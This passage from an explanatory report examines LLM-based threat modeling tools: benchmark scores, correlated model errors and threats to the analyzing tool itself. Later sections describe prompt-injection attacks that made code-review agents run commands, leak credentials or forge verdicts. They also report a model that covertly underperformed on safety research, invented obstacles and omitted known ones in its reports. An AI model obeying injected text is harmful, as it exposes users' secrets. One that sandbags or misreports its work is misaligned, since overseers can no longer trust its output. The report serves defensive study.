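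The result for the support feature is probably due largely to the catalogues. ThreMoLIA can use ATLAS and the OWASP list for LLM applications, while Microsoft's tool uses STRIDE rules. A rule-based tool with a dozen rules about language models might have found many of the 10 vulnerabilities too. The test shows that a tool without such information misses these vulnerabilities. Measuring how much the language model contributes would require testing a third tool that has the catalogues but no language model.

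Adamov and colleagues built ThreMoLIA themselves and tested it on only two applications. They ran each configuration three times and analyzed the aggregated results, so a user who runs the tool once may see lower coverage. The combined figure pools even more output, and they acknowledge that comparing it with a single run of Microsoft's tool isn't like-for-like.

A more serious limitation is that the ThreMoLIA evaluation did not count false positives. The paper argues that the second pass removes invented threats, and that the remaining ones are valid even if they match no known vulnerability, because a system has no fixed number of valid threats. A real application can indeed have flaws that nobody has listed, but counting every remaining threat as valid makes precision close to 100% by definition. The 92% score would be the same whether ThreMoLIA generated 80 threats or 800 to find the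 same vulnerabilities.

Evidence from a related task, investigating attacks, suggests that false positives are worth counting. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five frontier models on system logs from 51 scenarios, some malicious and some harmless. The models were good at spotting stolen data, but in the other tasks they often reported ordinary activity as an attack. Their explanations suggest that they were reacting to unusual names and high volumes of activity. Generating threats from a design is a different task, but a model could similarly flag anything that might be bad.

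### Comparisons with human threat models

Generated lists look weaker when the reference comes from human analysts. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 generated threat models with four baselines representing the work of novices and experts. Six tools had generated the threat models for two systems with biometric authentication. The generated threats somewhat resembled the human ones, but the tools performed poorly overall, particularly on expert-level threats. The choice of prompt affected the results about as much as the underlying model's reasoning ability.

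This is hard to reconcile with the 92% on VulnBank. The choice of models may explain the difference, since those in the benchmark date from 2025 at the latest and some were probably weaker than GPT-5. The kind of threat may also explain it. People build practice applications to teach well-known flaws, which appear many times in a model's training data. An expert's best threats often depend on an unusual feature of one design, such as falling back to a PIN when a fingerprint reader fails. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which explanation matters more.

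*Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs*, a larger comparison presented in September 2025, used 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats. It tested OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Anthropic's Sonnet, as a single agent and as two agents working together. The models found plausible threats, including some missing from the reference data, but their output fell short of expert work in depth and reliability.

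A quota on the number of threats also limits coverage. The 24 systems have an average of 31 known threats each in the reference list, so a list of 18 to 24 threats would cover only 58% to 77% of them even if every entry matched a different one. A low score can therefore reflect the requested length as much as the model's knowledge.

In her thesis, Batista tested prompts more closely on a single application, a sustainability data platform that contains no language model. She wrote a reference list of 17 threats, then ran STRIDE GPT with Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5. She tried four prompts: the default, the version with examples of threats to avoid, a version that made the model work through dependencies, entry and exit points, assets and trust boundaries before extending its list, and a combination of the last two.

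The combined prompt did best in most categories, and the two newer models gave more detail than Gemini 1.5 Pro. No model came consistently close to the reference list in all six categories. The combined prompt's advantage may be slightly inflated, because its steps follow the same OWASP process that Batista used to write the reference list and so should lead the model to similar answers.

### Tests that score labels

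Some high scores measure something easier than finding threats. *ACSE-Eval* (Munshi, Pathak and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 100 AWS cloud designs. Engineers produced the designs with help from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and pairs of security engineers then wrote threat models for them. Six other language models received the code that sets up each system, with or without code describing its diagram. Munshi and colleagues measured how much of the experts' threat models each one recovered. The table gives results for GPT-4.1 with three worked examples in the prompt and for Gemini 2.5 Pro with none. Both had the diagram code.

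| What the score compares | Possible labels | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE categories | 6 | 99% | 98% |
| OWASP Top 10 for web applications | 10 | 90% | 89% |
| ATT&CK techniques | Hundreds | 50% | 47% |
| CWE entries (types of software weakness) | Hundreds | 39% | 38% |
| AWS services involved | 146 | 56% | 53% |

The scores appear to compare labels rather than the threats themselves. If so, the 99% for STRIDE is weak evidence that the model found the right threats, because a model that writes one threat under each of the six headings will match every category the experts used, even if all six threats are wrong. The 39% for CWE is a better measure of whether the model found the particular flaws, though it may be too low because neighboring CWE entries can describe the same problem. All five scores measure recall, so extra wrong threats don't lower these scores either.

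Adding the diagram code usually helped the larger models a little. With three examples in the prompt, it raised GPT-4.1's CWE score from 35% to 39%. Adding examples helped GPT-4.1 on most measures but often hurt Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the small Claude 3.5 Haiku had only the setup code, examples cut its STRIDE score from 57% to 32%. A prompt that works well with one model can therefore lower another's scores, so a team that switches models needs to test its prompts again.

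Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, tested labeling on its own by giving small models a description of a threat to a 5G network and asking which STRIDE categories applied. The eight models, all from Meta's Llama 3 family or built on it, had 1 to 8 billion parameters. Some had additional training on telecommunications or security texts. Combining the models with different prompts and sampling settings gave 52 configurations, each tested on six threats. The main score was F1, reduced in proportion to the share of unusable answers.

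The best of the 52 configurations scored an F1 of 69%, and only 8 beat the trivial strategy of assigning all six categories to every threat. The six threats have 36 possible labels, of which 14 are correct, so that strategy would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 39%, for an F1 of 56%.

Specialized training did not reliably help. The security model matched or beat its general-purpose counterpart in some settings and lost to it in others. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones, which more often returned blank answers, made-up categories or explanations that contradicted their labels. No model replied that it could not determine the answer. These results don't carry over to frontier models, but they matter to a company that wants to run a small model on its own machines to keep its designs confidential.

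### Human analysts with published methods

People who follow a method also miss whole categories of threat. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues applied three published methods to the real system behind the report service, focusing on the parts that use generative AI. The AI-as-a-Service framework lists STRIDE threats for data, models and their environment. ADMIn lists attacks on datasets, models and inputs. ThreatFinderAI, which is partly automated, adds AI components such as prompts to the diagram and draws on ATLAS and other sources. The researchers then compared the threats with the 2025 OWASP list.

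| OWASP category | AI-as-a-Service | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data and model poisoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unbounded consumption | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supply chain | No | No | No |
| Improper output handling | No | No | No |
| Excessive agency | No | No | No |
| System prompt leakage | No | No | No |
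| Misinformation | No | No | No |

The tenth category, vector and embedding weaknesses, did not apply to the system. The researchers assigned a threat to a category only when the match was clear, so looser matching might fill a few gaps. But a method designed for AI systems did not identify prompt injection in a service that reads attachments from strangers. None of the three identified excessive agency, which would lead an analyst to ask whether the model has a general tool for sending email.

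A language model with the OWASP list in its prompt would probably write something under all nine headings, and a table like this one would show full coverage even if every entry were vague or wrong. Still, the comparison shows that the realistic alternative to a generated list is often an incomplete list written by people.

Seven members of the firm's development team rated the methods after reading a report on the results. They had not applied the methods themselves, so their ratings of effort are first impressions. They gave ThreatFinderAI the highest scores on all seven questions, including how well it identified AI threats and how little effort it would take. They considered prompt injection, data poisoning and the disclosure of sensitive information the most valuable findings, and one called prompt injection "a real eye-opener". All three are on the standard OWASP list, so even a fairly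 generic list can be useful to a team new to language models. To adopt a method, the team wanted templates, a short training session and a connection to their ticketing system.

### Different lists from the same prompt

Shostack + Friends' *Lessons from Threat Modeling Intensive With AI* describes a training course in which a student gave ChatGPT the same prompt three times. One run produced 20 threats and another produced 44. The post doesn't name the model version. The longer list is not necessarily better, because it may split the same problems more finely or add weak ones, but a team that ran the prompt once couldn't tell which kind of list it had. Shostack + Friends conclude that a whole threat model is too broad a task for a chatbot, and that results become less reliable as tasks get bigger.

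Two runs can also find nearly the same number of vulnerabilities without finding all the same ones. On VulnBank, ThreMoLIA scored 54 and 52, with 58 combined, so six vulnerabilities appeared only in the first output and four only in the second. Some of this difference may come from the added documentation rather than from chance.

Running a tool several times and combining the lists is therefore a simple way to find more real threats. If one run has a 60% chance of including a particular threat, three independent runs have a 94% chance of including it at least once. The gain is smaller when runs tend to miss the same threats, and both of those VulnBank outputs missed the same five vulnerabilities. Combining lists also collects more wrong threats. Reviewers rejected 22 of 40 generated threats in the earlier scoring example, so three such runs could leave them with up to 66 to reject.

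Making a model's output more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more complete. Munshi and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words, to zero. This makes runs more alike, so a threat missed in one run is likely to be missed in the others. In their tests with random sampling, Pourhanifeh and colleagues asked each question ten times and normally kept the labels that appeared in at least half of the answers. This kind of vote suits questions with a fixed set of answers, but it is a bad way to build a list of threats because it discards a real threat that only one run in ten found. Combining the lists from all the runs and checking the rare entries takes longer but keeps that threat.

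Variation also makes comparisons between tools less reliable when each tool has been run only once. Human analysts vary too. Adams said in his interview that people have bad days, and that some STRIDE GPT users had found valid threats that were missing from their earlier threat models.

### Why the scores are hard to interpret

Nobody has a complete list of the threats to a real system. Experts leave things out, disagree about what matters and write at different levels of detail. Practice applications partly solve this, because their flaws are known to exist. But their creators chose those flaws, usually because they are common and easy to teach. A tool can score well on one by listing the usual problems of web software while making little use of the diagram.

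Researchers could test how much of the coverage comes from this by giving the tool the diagram of a different banking application and counting how many of VulnBank's 63 vulnerabilities its threats appear to cover. A count of 40 would mean that most of the 58 reflects general knowledge of banking software, while a count of 10 would mean that the tool is using the description. Adamov and colleagues report no such test. General knowledge is still useful to a team that lacks it, but the team could get much of it from a checklist.

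The models may also have been trained on the answers, since AzureGoat and VulnBank are public and GPT-5's training data could include their code and write-ups. Adamov and colleagues renamed both applications before giving them to the model. Renaming stops the model from looking up the name, but an unusual combination of features could still identify the application. Testing on new applications that stay private until after the test would be a stronger safeguard.

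Even with a perfect reference list, someone has to decide which of the tool's threats match those on the list. Suppose the list for the report service contains "a hidden line in a PDF makes the model fetch another customer's record", and the tool writes "malicious input manipulates the model into revealing sensitive data". A generous expert would accept the match because the general mechanism is right, but a strict one would reject it because it mentions neither the PDF nor the lookup and so doesn't help anyone find the fix.

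Automated scoring has its own problems with such pairs. Mollaeefar and colleagues used sentence transformers to turn each sentence into a vector, then compared the vectors. But two threats with similar wording can need different repairs. For example, customer B's orders could leak through a faulty query or through a hidden instruction. Batista had a language model score the target, the weakness and the attack method separately, which shows where two threats match only in part. But 30% of the total score rewarded consistency with the reference list, so a real threat missing from the list could lower the score.

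The choice of reference list and matching rule can change a coverage score more than a better model would, so the score means little unless the reader knows both. Few of these studies measured precision for generated threats. The Carnegie Mellon project did, but only on a handful of threats from one application.

The results are also old for this field. The newest model in any of these tests of generated threat lists is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Evidence on later models is mostly anecdotal. For example, Shostack + Friends found that the published threat model from Claude Opus 4.7 mixed up targets, attack routes and consequences in its list of assets, which made it hard to act on, though it also identified several serious flaws in the code, including SQL injection. Current models probably cover more real threats than the 2025 figures suggest, but it is much less clear whether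 they also produce fewer wrong ones.

A team can get a more relevant answer by testing the tool on a few internal systems whose incidents and penetration test findings it already knows. It can give the tool descriptions of those systems from before the problems were found, run it several times, and count the known problems the tool finds, the threats reviewers reject and the hours reviewers spend. This would measure current performance on the systems the team has to protect. The model is also unlikely to have seen the answers, because the systems were never public.

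## Why one language model may miss the weaknesses of another

The report service contains a language model, and so does the tool that analyzes it. Both models probably learned from much of the same public text, and their developers probably trained them in similar ways. If so, the analyzing model could overlook the very weaknesses that make the target system dangerous. The argument has three premises:

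1. The analyzing model and the model in the target system share training data or training methods.
2. Models that share these tend to make the same mistakes.
3. A model that is prone to a mistake tends to overlook it when analyzing another system.

When a company uses the same model to run a system and to threat model it, the training is certainly shared. Models from different companies may also share training, but this is usually a guess because developers rarely publish their training data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. One model from Google and one from Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public statement that the two are related.

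### Knowing about a weakness and having it

A language model can identify some weaknesses it shares with the system it analyzes, so the premise that it overlooks its own mistakes is only partly true. Prompt injection works on every current language model, including any that a team might use for the analysis, but a model can still list it as a threat because its training data includes many descriptions of the attack. On VulnBank, ThreMoLIA found all the flaws in the AI support feature, while Microsoft's rule-based tool, which has no language model and so shares no training with the target, found none.

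The premise is more convincing for weaknesses that come from a false belief. Suppose the report writer's lookup is restricted only by the instruction "never reveal one customer's data to another". An analyzing model that treats this instruction as a working safeguard will consider the PDF attack already handled and leave it out of the threat model. If a language model also wrote the code, the same belief may explain why it added an instruction instead of restricting the query.

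Some weaknesses are undocumented quirks, such as an odd string of characters that makes one particular model ignore its instructions. Neither the analyzing model nor a human expert working from a diagram can list these. People find them by attacking the running system.

### How shared misses add up

A team worried about blind spots will often add a second reviewer, but this helps less if both reviewers miss the same threats.

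Suppose each reviewer misses a threat with probability m. If their misses are independent, both miss it with probability m². If their misses have correlation ρ, the probability is

P(both miss) = m² + ρm(1 − m)

This follows from the definition of correlation. If a miss counts as 1 and a find as 0, the covariance of the two reviewers' results is P(both miss) − m², and the variance of each is m(1 − m). Dividing the covariance by the variance gives ρ.

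With m = 0.3 and ρ = 0.5, the probability that both reviewers miss a threat is 0.195, compared with 0.09 if their misses were independent. One reviewer alone would miss 30% of the threats, so the second still helps, but it reduces misses by only 10.5 percentage points instead of 21. In general, the second reviewer reduces the miss rate by (1 − ρ)m(1 − m), so ρ is the fraction of its benefit that correlation removes.

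ThreMoLIA missed 9 of VulnBank's 63 vulnerabilities when it had some project documentation and 11 when it had more. By a rough calculation, about 1.6 vulnerabilities (9 × 11 ÷ 63) would be missed by both configurations if the misses were independent, but 5 were. An overlap that large would happen by chance only about 0.6% of the time, and the correlation between the misses is about 0.41. Adding the second output to the first therefore caught 4 of the 9 vulnerabilities the first had missed, compared with about 7 if the misses had been independent.

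Both configurations ran on GPT-5, so the calculation shows how far one model repeats its own misses. It doesn't show that GPT-5 has a blind spot of its own, because some threats are harder for everyone to find. Suppose 8 of the 63 vulnerabilities are hard, and each configuration has a 75% chance of missing each of these and a 7% chance of missing each of the other 55. Even if the configurations are otherwise independent, on average each will miss about 10 vulnerabilities and both will miss almost 5 of the same ones, which is close to the actual result.

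If GPT-5 missed the five vulnerabilities because of a weakness that other models don't share, a second model should find them. If it missed them because the diagram and documents contain too little information to reveal them, a second model would waste money, and the team needs to supply better information instead.

### How often models are wrong together

The premise with the most evidence is that similar models make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues examined questions that two models both got wrong on two public multiple-choice leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, the pair chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture gave the same wrong answer more often. So did more accurate models, even when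 they came from different companies.

These figures show which wrong answer the models choose, but a threat list fails whenever both models miss the same threat, for whatever reason. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that also captures how often models are right or wrong together. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by chance, so raw agreement makes accurate models look alike. Their measure, CAPA, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce and divides the result by the largest possible excess over chance:

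CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The observed agreement is calculated from the probabilities the models assign to each answer, and two different wrong answers count as disagreement. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

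*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) comes closest to measuring the correlation in the formula above. In the study, language models judged which of two responses to a prompt was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on 400 pairs from the RewardBench benchmark. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The researchers estimated that the three judges provided about as much statistical information as 1.4 independent ones.

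Accurate models can still be a good choice when their errors are highly correlated. The table uses Hossain and colleagues' averages for six frontier judges and five small open-weight ones. For judges with different error rates a and b, the formula becomes ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)).

| Pair of judges | Error rates | Correlation | Both wrong if independent | Both wrong by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
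| Two open-weight | 34%, 34% | 0.20 | 11.6% | 16.0% |
| Two frontier | 11%, 11% | 0.44 | 1.2% | 5.5% |
| One of each | 11%, 34% | 0.07 | 3.7% | 4.8% |

Two frontier judges share a larger proportion of their errors than two open-weight judges do, but they are wrong together about a third as often because each makes fewer errors. A frontier judge and an open-weight judge are wrong together slightly less often still. But the open-weight judge is wrong on a third of the items, so a team that followed up all its objections would spend much of its time on false alarms.

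Difficulty could explain some of this correlation, as it could on VulnBank. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for it by using the open-weight judges' results to estimate how hard each item was. The correlation between frontier judges hardly changed on RewardBench and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on a second dataset. However, an adjustment based on weak models may not capture what is hard for strong ones. Goel and colleagues separately found that models were only slightly more alike on harder questions.

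Wrong labels in the benchmark are another possible cause. If a reference label is wrong, every judge that decides the item correctly is marked wrong. Suppose 3% of the labels are wrong, strong judges decide those items correctly, and each judge makes independent errors on 5% of the rest. Any two judges would then appear to err together about five times as often as expected by chance. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with another kind of automated judge and also finds correlated errors. It lists disagreement among the human raters and shared training as possible causes, but its data can't separate them.

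All these studies compare models that answer the same questions. None measures whether an analyzing model is more likely to miss a threat when it has the same weakness as its target. The studies make the second premise probable, but they add no evidence about the third beyond the VulnBank results.

### A model that filters its own threats

Shared beliefs are also a problem when a language model checks the output of another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether free-text answers from 39 models were correct, without showing the judges the right answers. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from a smaller model in its own family correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on a multiple-choice version of the questions, the smaller Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. Across all nine judges, models whose mistakes were more similar to the judge's got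 higher scores, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

Shared errors can explain this even if judges don't favor their own answers. A judge that would have given the same wrong answer marks it as correct. Kim and colleagues found the same effect, with judges overrating models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the judge's own company.

The same problem affects tools like ThreMoLIA that use a language model to filter the generated list of threats. A model that wrongly inferred a vector database from the system description may well infer it again when it checks the list. The earlier scoring example had 18 real threats and 22 wrong ones. If the filter keeps all the real threats and lets through 20% of the wrong ones, precision rises from 45% to about 80%. If it repeats many of the errors that produced the wrong threats and lets through 60% of them, precision reaches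 only 58%.

The filter can't improve coverage in either case, because it only removes entries. If the generating model mistook an instruction for a safeguard and left out the PDF attack, the filter can't add it. A reviewer looking for missing threats has to start from the system description, preferably before seeing the first list.

### Attacks newer than the training data

A model's training data ends at a cutoff date, and the model has no information about later attacks unless someone supplies it. For example, GPT-5's training data can't include the OWASP list for agents, which came out four months after the model. This matters little when a new list just names older attacks, but it matters more for new techniques.

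A second model doesn't help with an attack that is newer than both models' training cutoffs. Suppose 5% of the threats to a system are that new, and each model independently misses 30% of the rest. Together they miss about 14% of all threats, compared with 9% if none were too new for them. Adding a third or fourth model with an equally old cutoff can't bring the figure below 5%.

An old training cutoff can also produce false positives. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), models from OpenAI and Google reviewed code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. A keyword search of the reviewers' 1,995 false positives traced 187 to gaps or habits in the reviewers' own training, and 136 of these flagged a tool or feature as nonexistent. A model reviewing a threat list could likewise strike out a real threat because the threat involves a product released after the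 model's cutoff.

Retrieval works well for documented attacks. If a tool adds the current ATLAS and OWASP entries to the prompt, the model's training cutoff doesn't matter for anything in those entries, as long as someone keeps the tool's copies up to date. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that in code review, using a reviewer from another model family reduces correlated errors, but that blind spots remain wherever both models' training data is thin and neither has an outside reference.

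Retrieval also gives the team a way to diagnose a miss. Shostack + Associates warn that the model's own explanation of a miss is unreliable, but the team can add the relevant catalogue entry to the prompt and rerun the analysis several times. If the threat now appears consistently, the model lacked the information or wasn't prompted to use it. If the threat still doesn't appear, the model is failing to apply the entry.

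### Correct definitions, wrong applications

A person who can define excessive agency will usually recognize it in a design. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that we can't safely assume the same of a language model. Exams work on people because human misunderstandings follow a few predictable patterns, so a small set of well-chosen questions can rule them out. A model may misunderstand a concept in ways that no person would, so it can pass the exam without understanding the concept. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of legend.

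"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After giving a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the time to produce an example that met given constraints, and 40% of the time to edit an example correctly. They also got about 27% of yes-or-no questions about whether something was an example wrong, which the paper reports as a 55% failure rate because its scale sets random guessing at 100%. In one case GPT-4o explained a rhyme scheme correctly, wrote a verse that didn't follow it, and then correctly answered that the verse didn't rhyme.

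In Shostack + Friends' *Mansplaining your threat model, as a service*, Shostack says he thinks the idea applies to threat modeling with language models, but he doesn't know how it should change the way people use them. If he is right, a model that is threat modeling the report service could explain trust boundaries perfectly and still fail to put one between the report writer and the customer records.

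Research on software security supports the same conclusion. *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (Siddiq, Sekerak et al., 2025) tested five models using Bloom's taxonomy, an educational scheme that ranks six levels of learning from lowest to highest: remembering, understanding, applying, analyzing, evaluating and creating. The tests ranged from multiple-choice questions to university projects. The models did well at recalling facts and identifying known vulnerabilities, but much worse at evaluating architectures and creating secure systems. The researchers also cataloged 51 misconceptions that recurred in the models' answers.

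Threat modeling draws mostly on the upper levels of the taxonomy. But people also find design harder than recall, so lower performance at those levels doesn't by itself show that models fail differently from people. Both studies also used models that are now old or small. Mancoridis and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, among others, and Siddiq and colleagues used models such as GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Current models probably do better, but a team can easily test for a gap between defining a concept and applying it. The team can ask a model to define excessive agency, then give it a version of the report service with a general email tool and see whether it flags the tool.

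Narrower questions may reduce the problem because whoever writes them has already worked out part of how the concepts apply to the system. A model asked to "list the threats to this system" has to work all of that out itself. A more specific question would be "Who can influence the text that flows from the message store to the report writer, and what can the report writer do after reading it?" Answering that question leads almost directly to the PDF attack.

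*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) offers some support from the review of scientific papers. Two models found only a small fraction of 145 errors that the researchers had planted, and adding one sentence that told them to verify the content roughly doubled the number found. But somebody has to think of the narrow question, and if the same model writes and answers the questions, a gap in its knowledge will affect both the questions and the answers.

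### Unfinished work that looks finished

A model may also leave out a threat it could have found. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra sometimes did worse work on safety research without telling the user (quoted at length in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*). Researchers noticed the model abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. In most of these sessions its written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's automated monitors didn't flag the behavior as misalignment.

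OpenAI then ran a controlled comparison, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* from IT之家. The researchers kept the code identical and changed only the names, comments and documentation, so that the same task looked like either safety research or work on AI capabilities. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

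The news report also gives the results of removing some of the runs:

| Runs removed | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| None | 6 points |
| Open refusals | 5 points |
| Also those whose reasoning showed an intention to withhold help | 4.7 points |
| Also those whose reasoning showed even brief ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

The model's doubts are therefore associated with most of the gap, although it rarely wrote that it had decided to do less. OpenAI found no evidence of a strategy to obstruct safety research and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. Adding an instruction to be careful widened the gap by half.

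OpenAI's comparison used coding tasks, so whether the effect extends to threat modeling is an open question, but there is reason to suspect that it might. thezvi also quotes Jessica Taylor, who looked at the open refusals and found reluctance to help with red-teaming tasks such as developing exploits. A useful threat description explains how an attack works, and descriptions of the most serious threats read most like instructions for an attacker. If a model withheld these, its list would still look complete, and further runs of the same model would tend to leave out the same entries. Newer versions haven't clearly solved the problem. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* cites OpenAI's finding that the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work.

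Teams can borrow OpenAI's method by describing the same architecture once as a customer service product and once as a system for monitoring AI agents. They can run the model several times on each description and compare the threats it lists. If the lists for the monitoring system are consistently shorter or vaguer, the model's reluctance is a likely reason. A second model without that reluctance could then supply the missing threats.

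### Changing the reviewer

The most common way to address shared blind spots is to use a model from a different family. Song's experiment tests this on a task closer to threat modeling than answering exam questions is. Reviewers had to find 150 errors planted in 30 documents and programs. One review by Claude Opus 4.6 in a new session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 errors (57%), while two reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 found 64 (43%).

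The mixed pair still missed 65 errors. Independent reviewers with the same individual scores would have missed about 54, and the difference corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31. The comparison also doesn't show that the mixed pair did better because its models came from different families. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. The scoring may also have favored it, since software matched the findings to Korean error descriptions, and 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the main comparison were in English. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from another family, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

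Switching to a frontier model from another company may not be enough to avoid shared errors. In Hossain and colleagues' data, the average correlation between errors was 0.42 for frontier judges from different companies and 0.40 for three Gemini models. The two studies use different tasks, and models may differ more in the problems they notice than in which of two answers they prefer. It is therefore reasonable for a team to try a model from a second family and check whether it finds anything new.

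People also share blind spots. The three methods that analysts applied to the real report service all missed excessive agency. But people may share fewer errors than models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites earlier research in which the usual range for human forecasters was 0.1 to 0.3. The human and model figures come from different sets of questions, so the size of the difference is uncertain. If two analysts each miss 30% of threats, both would miss the same 13% of threats if their errors had a correlation of 0.2, and the same 19.5% if the correlation were 0.5.

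A team that already uses a model can judge a possible second reviewer, human or not, by how strongly its misses correlate with the model's. The team can estimate this on internal systems with known problems, like those suggested earlier for testing tools. Suppose the model misses 12 of 40 known problems and the candidate misses 15. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same 4.5 problems on average. An actual overlap of 5 would make the candidate a good second reviewer. An overlap of 11 would mean that the candidate catches only one of the model's 12 misses, and the team should look for another reviewer.

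## The analyzing tool as a target with its own threats

A tool that uses a language model to find threats is itself an LLM system, so it needs its own threat model. Its output lists the company's weaknesses, so an attacker would want to read it.

Suppose the company behind the report service runs such a tool whenever somebody proposes a code change. A collector gathers the source code, design documents and descriptions of any tools the report writer can call. An analyzer puts this material into a prompt, sends it to a model at an outside provider and receives the answer. A publisher adds the threats to a list, opens tickets for engineers and sometimes proposes code changes. The tool holds a key for the provider's service and a token for the repository and the ticketing system, and it logs every run.

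One trust boundary lies between the collector and the people who wrote what it reads. The company's engineers wrote most of the code, but strangers wrote the libraries it uses, and in an open-source project anyone can propose a change. Another boundary separates the company from the provider, which receives the whole design. The boundary between the analyzer and the publisher is the easiest to overlook because both run inside the company. But a stranger's text may have shaped the model's answer, and the publisher has permission to change things.

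STRIDE turns up threats of every kind:

| Category | Example for the analyzing tool |
|---|---|
| Spoofing | A stranger's text poses as a note from the project's maintainers |
| Tampering | Someone edits a design document to describe a safeguard that doesn't exist |
| Repudiation | Nobody can show which documents and which model produced a clean result |
| Information disclosure | Keys or unfixed weaknesses end up in a log or a public comment |
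| Denial of service | Huge files or upsetting text stop the model from finishing the analysis |
| Elevation of privilege | Text from someone with no access makes the tool use its own token |

PHANTOM-B covers prompt injection too, but several of its other categories cover problems that STRIDE would not bring to mind. A team that treats telling the model never to print a key as a safeguard is anthropomorphizing it. Non-explainability matters when an engineer asks why a threat is missing, so the company needs a record of the material, prompt and model version used to produce each threat list. The company can't remove poisoned documents from the model's training data, but it can choose another model. Bias might mean that the tool judges the same comment differently in Estonian and in English. Hallucination produces the invented components described earlier, and over-reliance leads reviewers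 to miss them.

The category of missing security engineering covers flaws in the software around the model. Cybernews' *Claude Code's preview pane could leak your secrets* describes one that Noma Labs found in the desktop version of Anthropic's coding agent. If a developer asked the agent to review a malicious report file, the preview could send the developer's keys to an attacker. Anthropic has since fixed the flaw.

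### Instructions in the analyzed material

In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan and two researchers from Johns Hopkins University showed that prompt injection works against Claude Code Security Review, a tool that uses Anthropic's Claude model to check pull requests (proposed code changes) for vulnerabilities. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, text in the title of a pull request made the tool run commands, find credentials and print them in a log or as a security finding. The same kind of attack worked on agents from Google and GitHub.

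The three companies paid a total of $1,937 in bounties, and their fixes were narrow. Anthropic rated the problem critical and removed one of its agent's tools, while Google added warnings to its agent's instructions. GitHub classified it as a known limitation of the architecture. Guan told SecurityWeek that Anthropic's agent still has more tools than a security review needs, and that the attack would still work in principle with different text, although he had not tried to bypass the fix completely. None of the companies published a security advisory, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, so people running older versions had no warning to update.

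The tool's documentation, Anthropic's *Claude Code Security Review*, warns that it is "not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and is only for trusted pull requests, which are the ones that least need a security review. A change from a trusted person can also still depend on an unsafe library. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* reports that text spread through a library's source code could make coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI run an attacker's code while they assessed the library's security.

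Attacks like these still seem to be rare. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for hidden text addressed to AI agents. They found 43 attacks, of which 19 were meant to steal secrets, 16 to use the agent for a side job, and 8 to forge its verdict. Only two were aimed specifically at code review agents. The search covered only text that GitHub doesn't display to readers, so it would have missed an attack in a visible title like Guan's.

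Nakibly and Babo then replayed the 43 attacks against five current models with simulated tools. Four models never followed the attacker's instructions. The fifth, a small and fast model, followed them in 8 cases. It followed half of the attacks that tried to forge a verdict, but only 4 of the 19 that tried to steal secrets. This is a concern for analyzing tools because their main output is a verdict, and teams may well choose a small model for a job that runs on every change.

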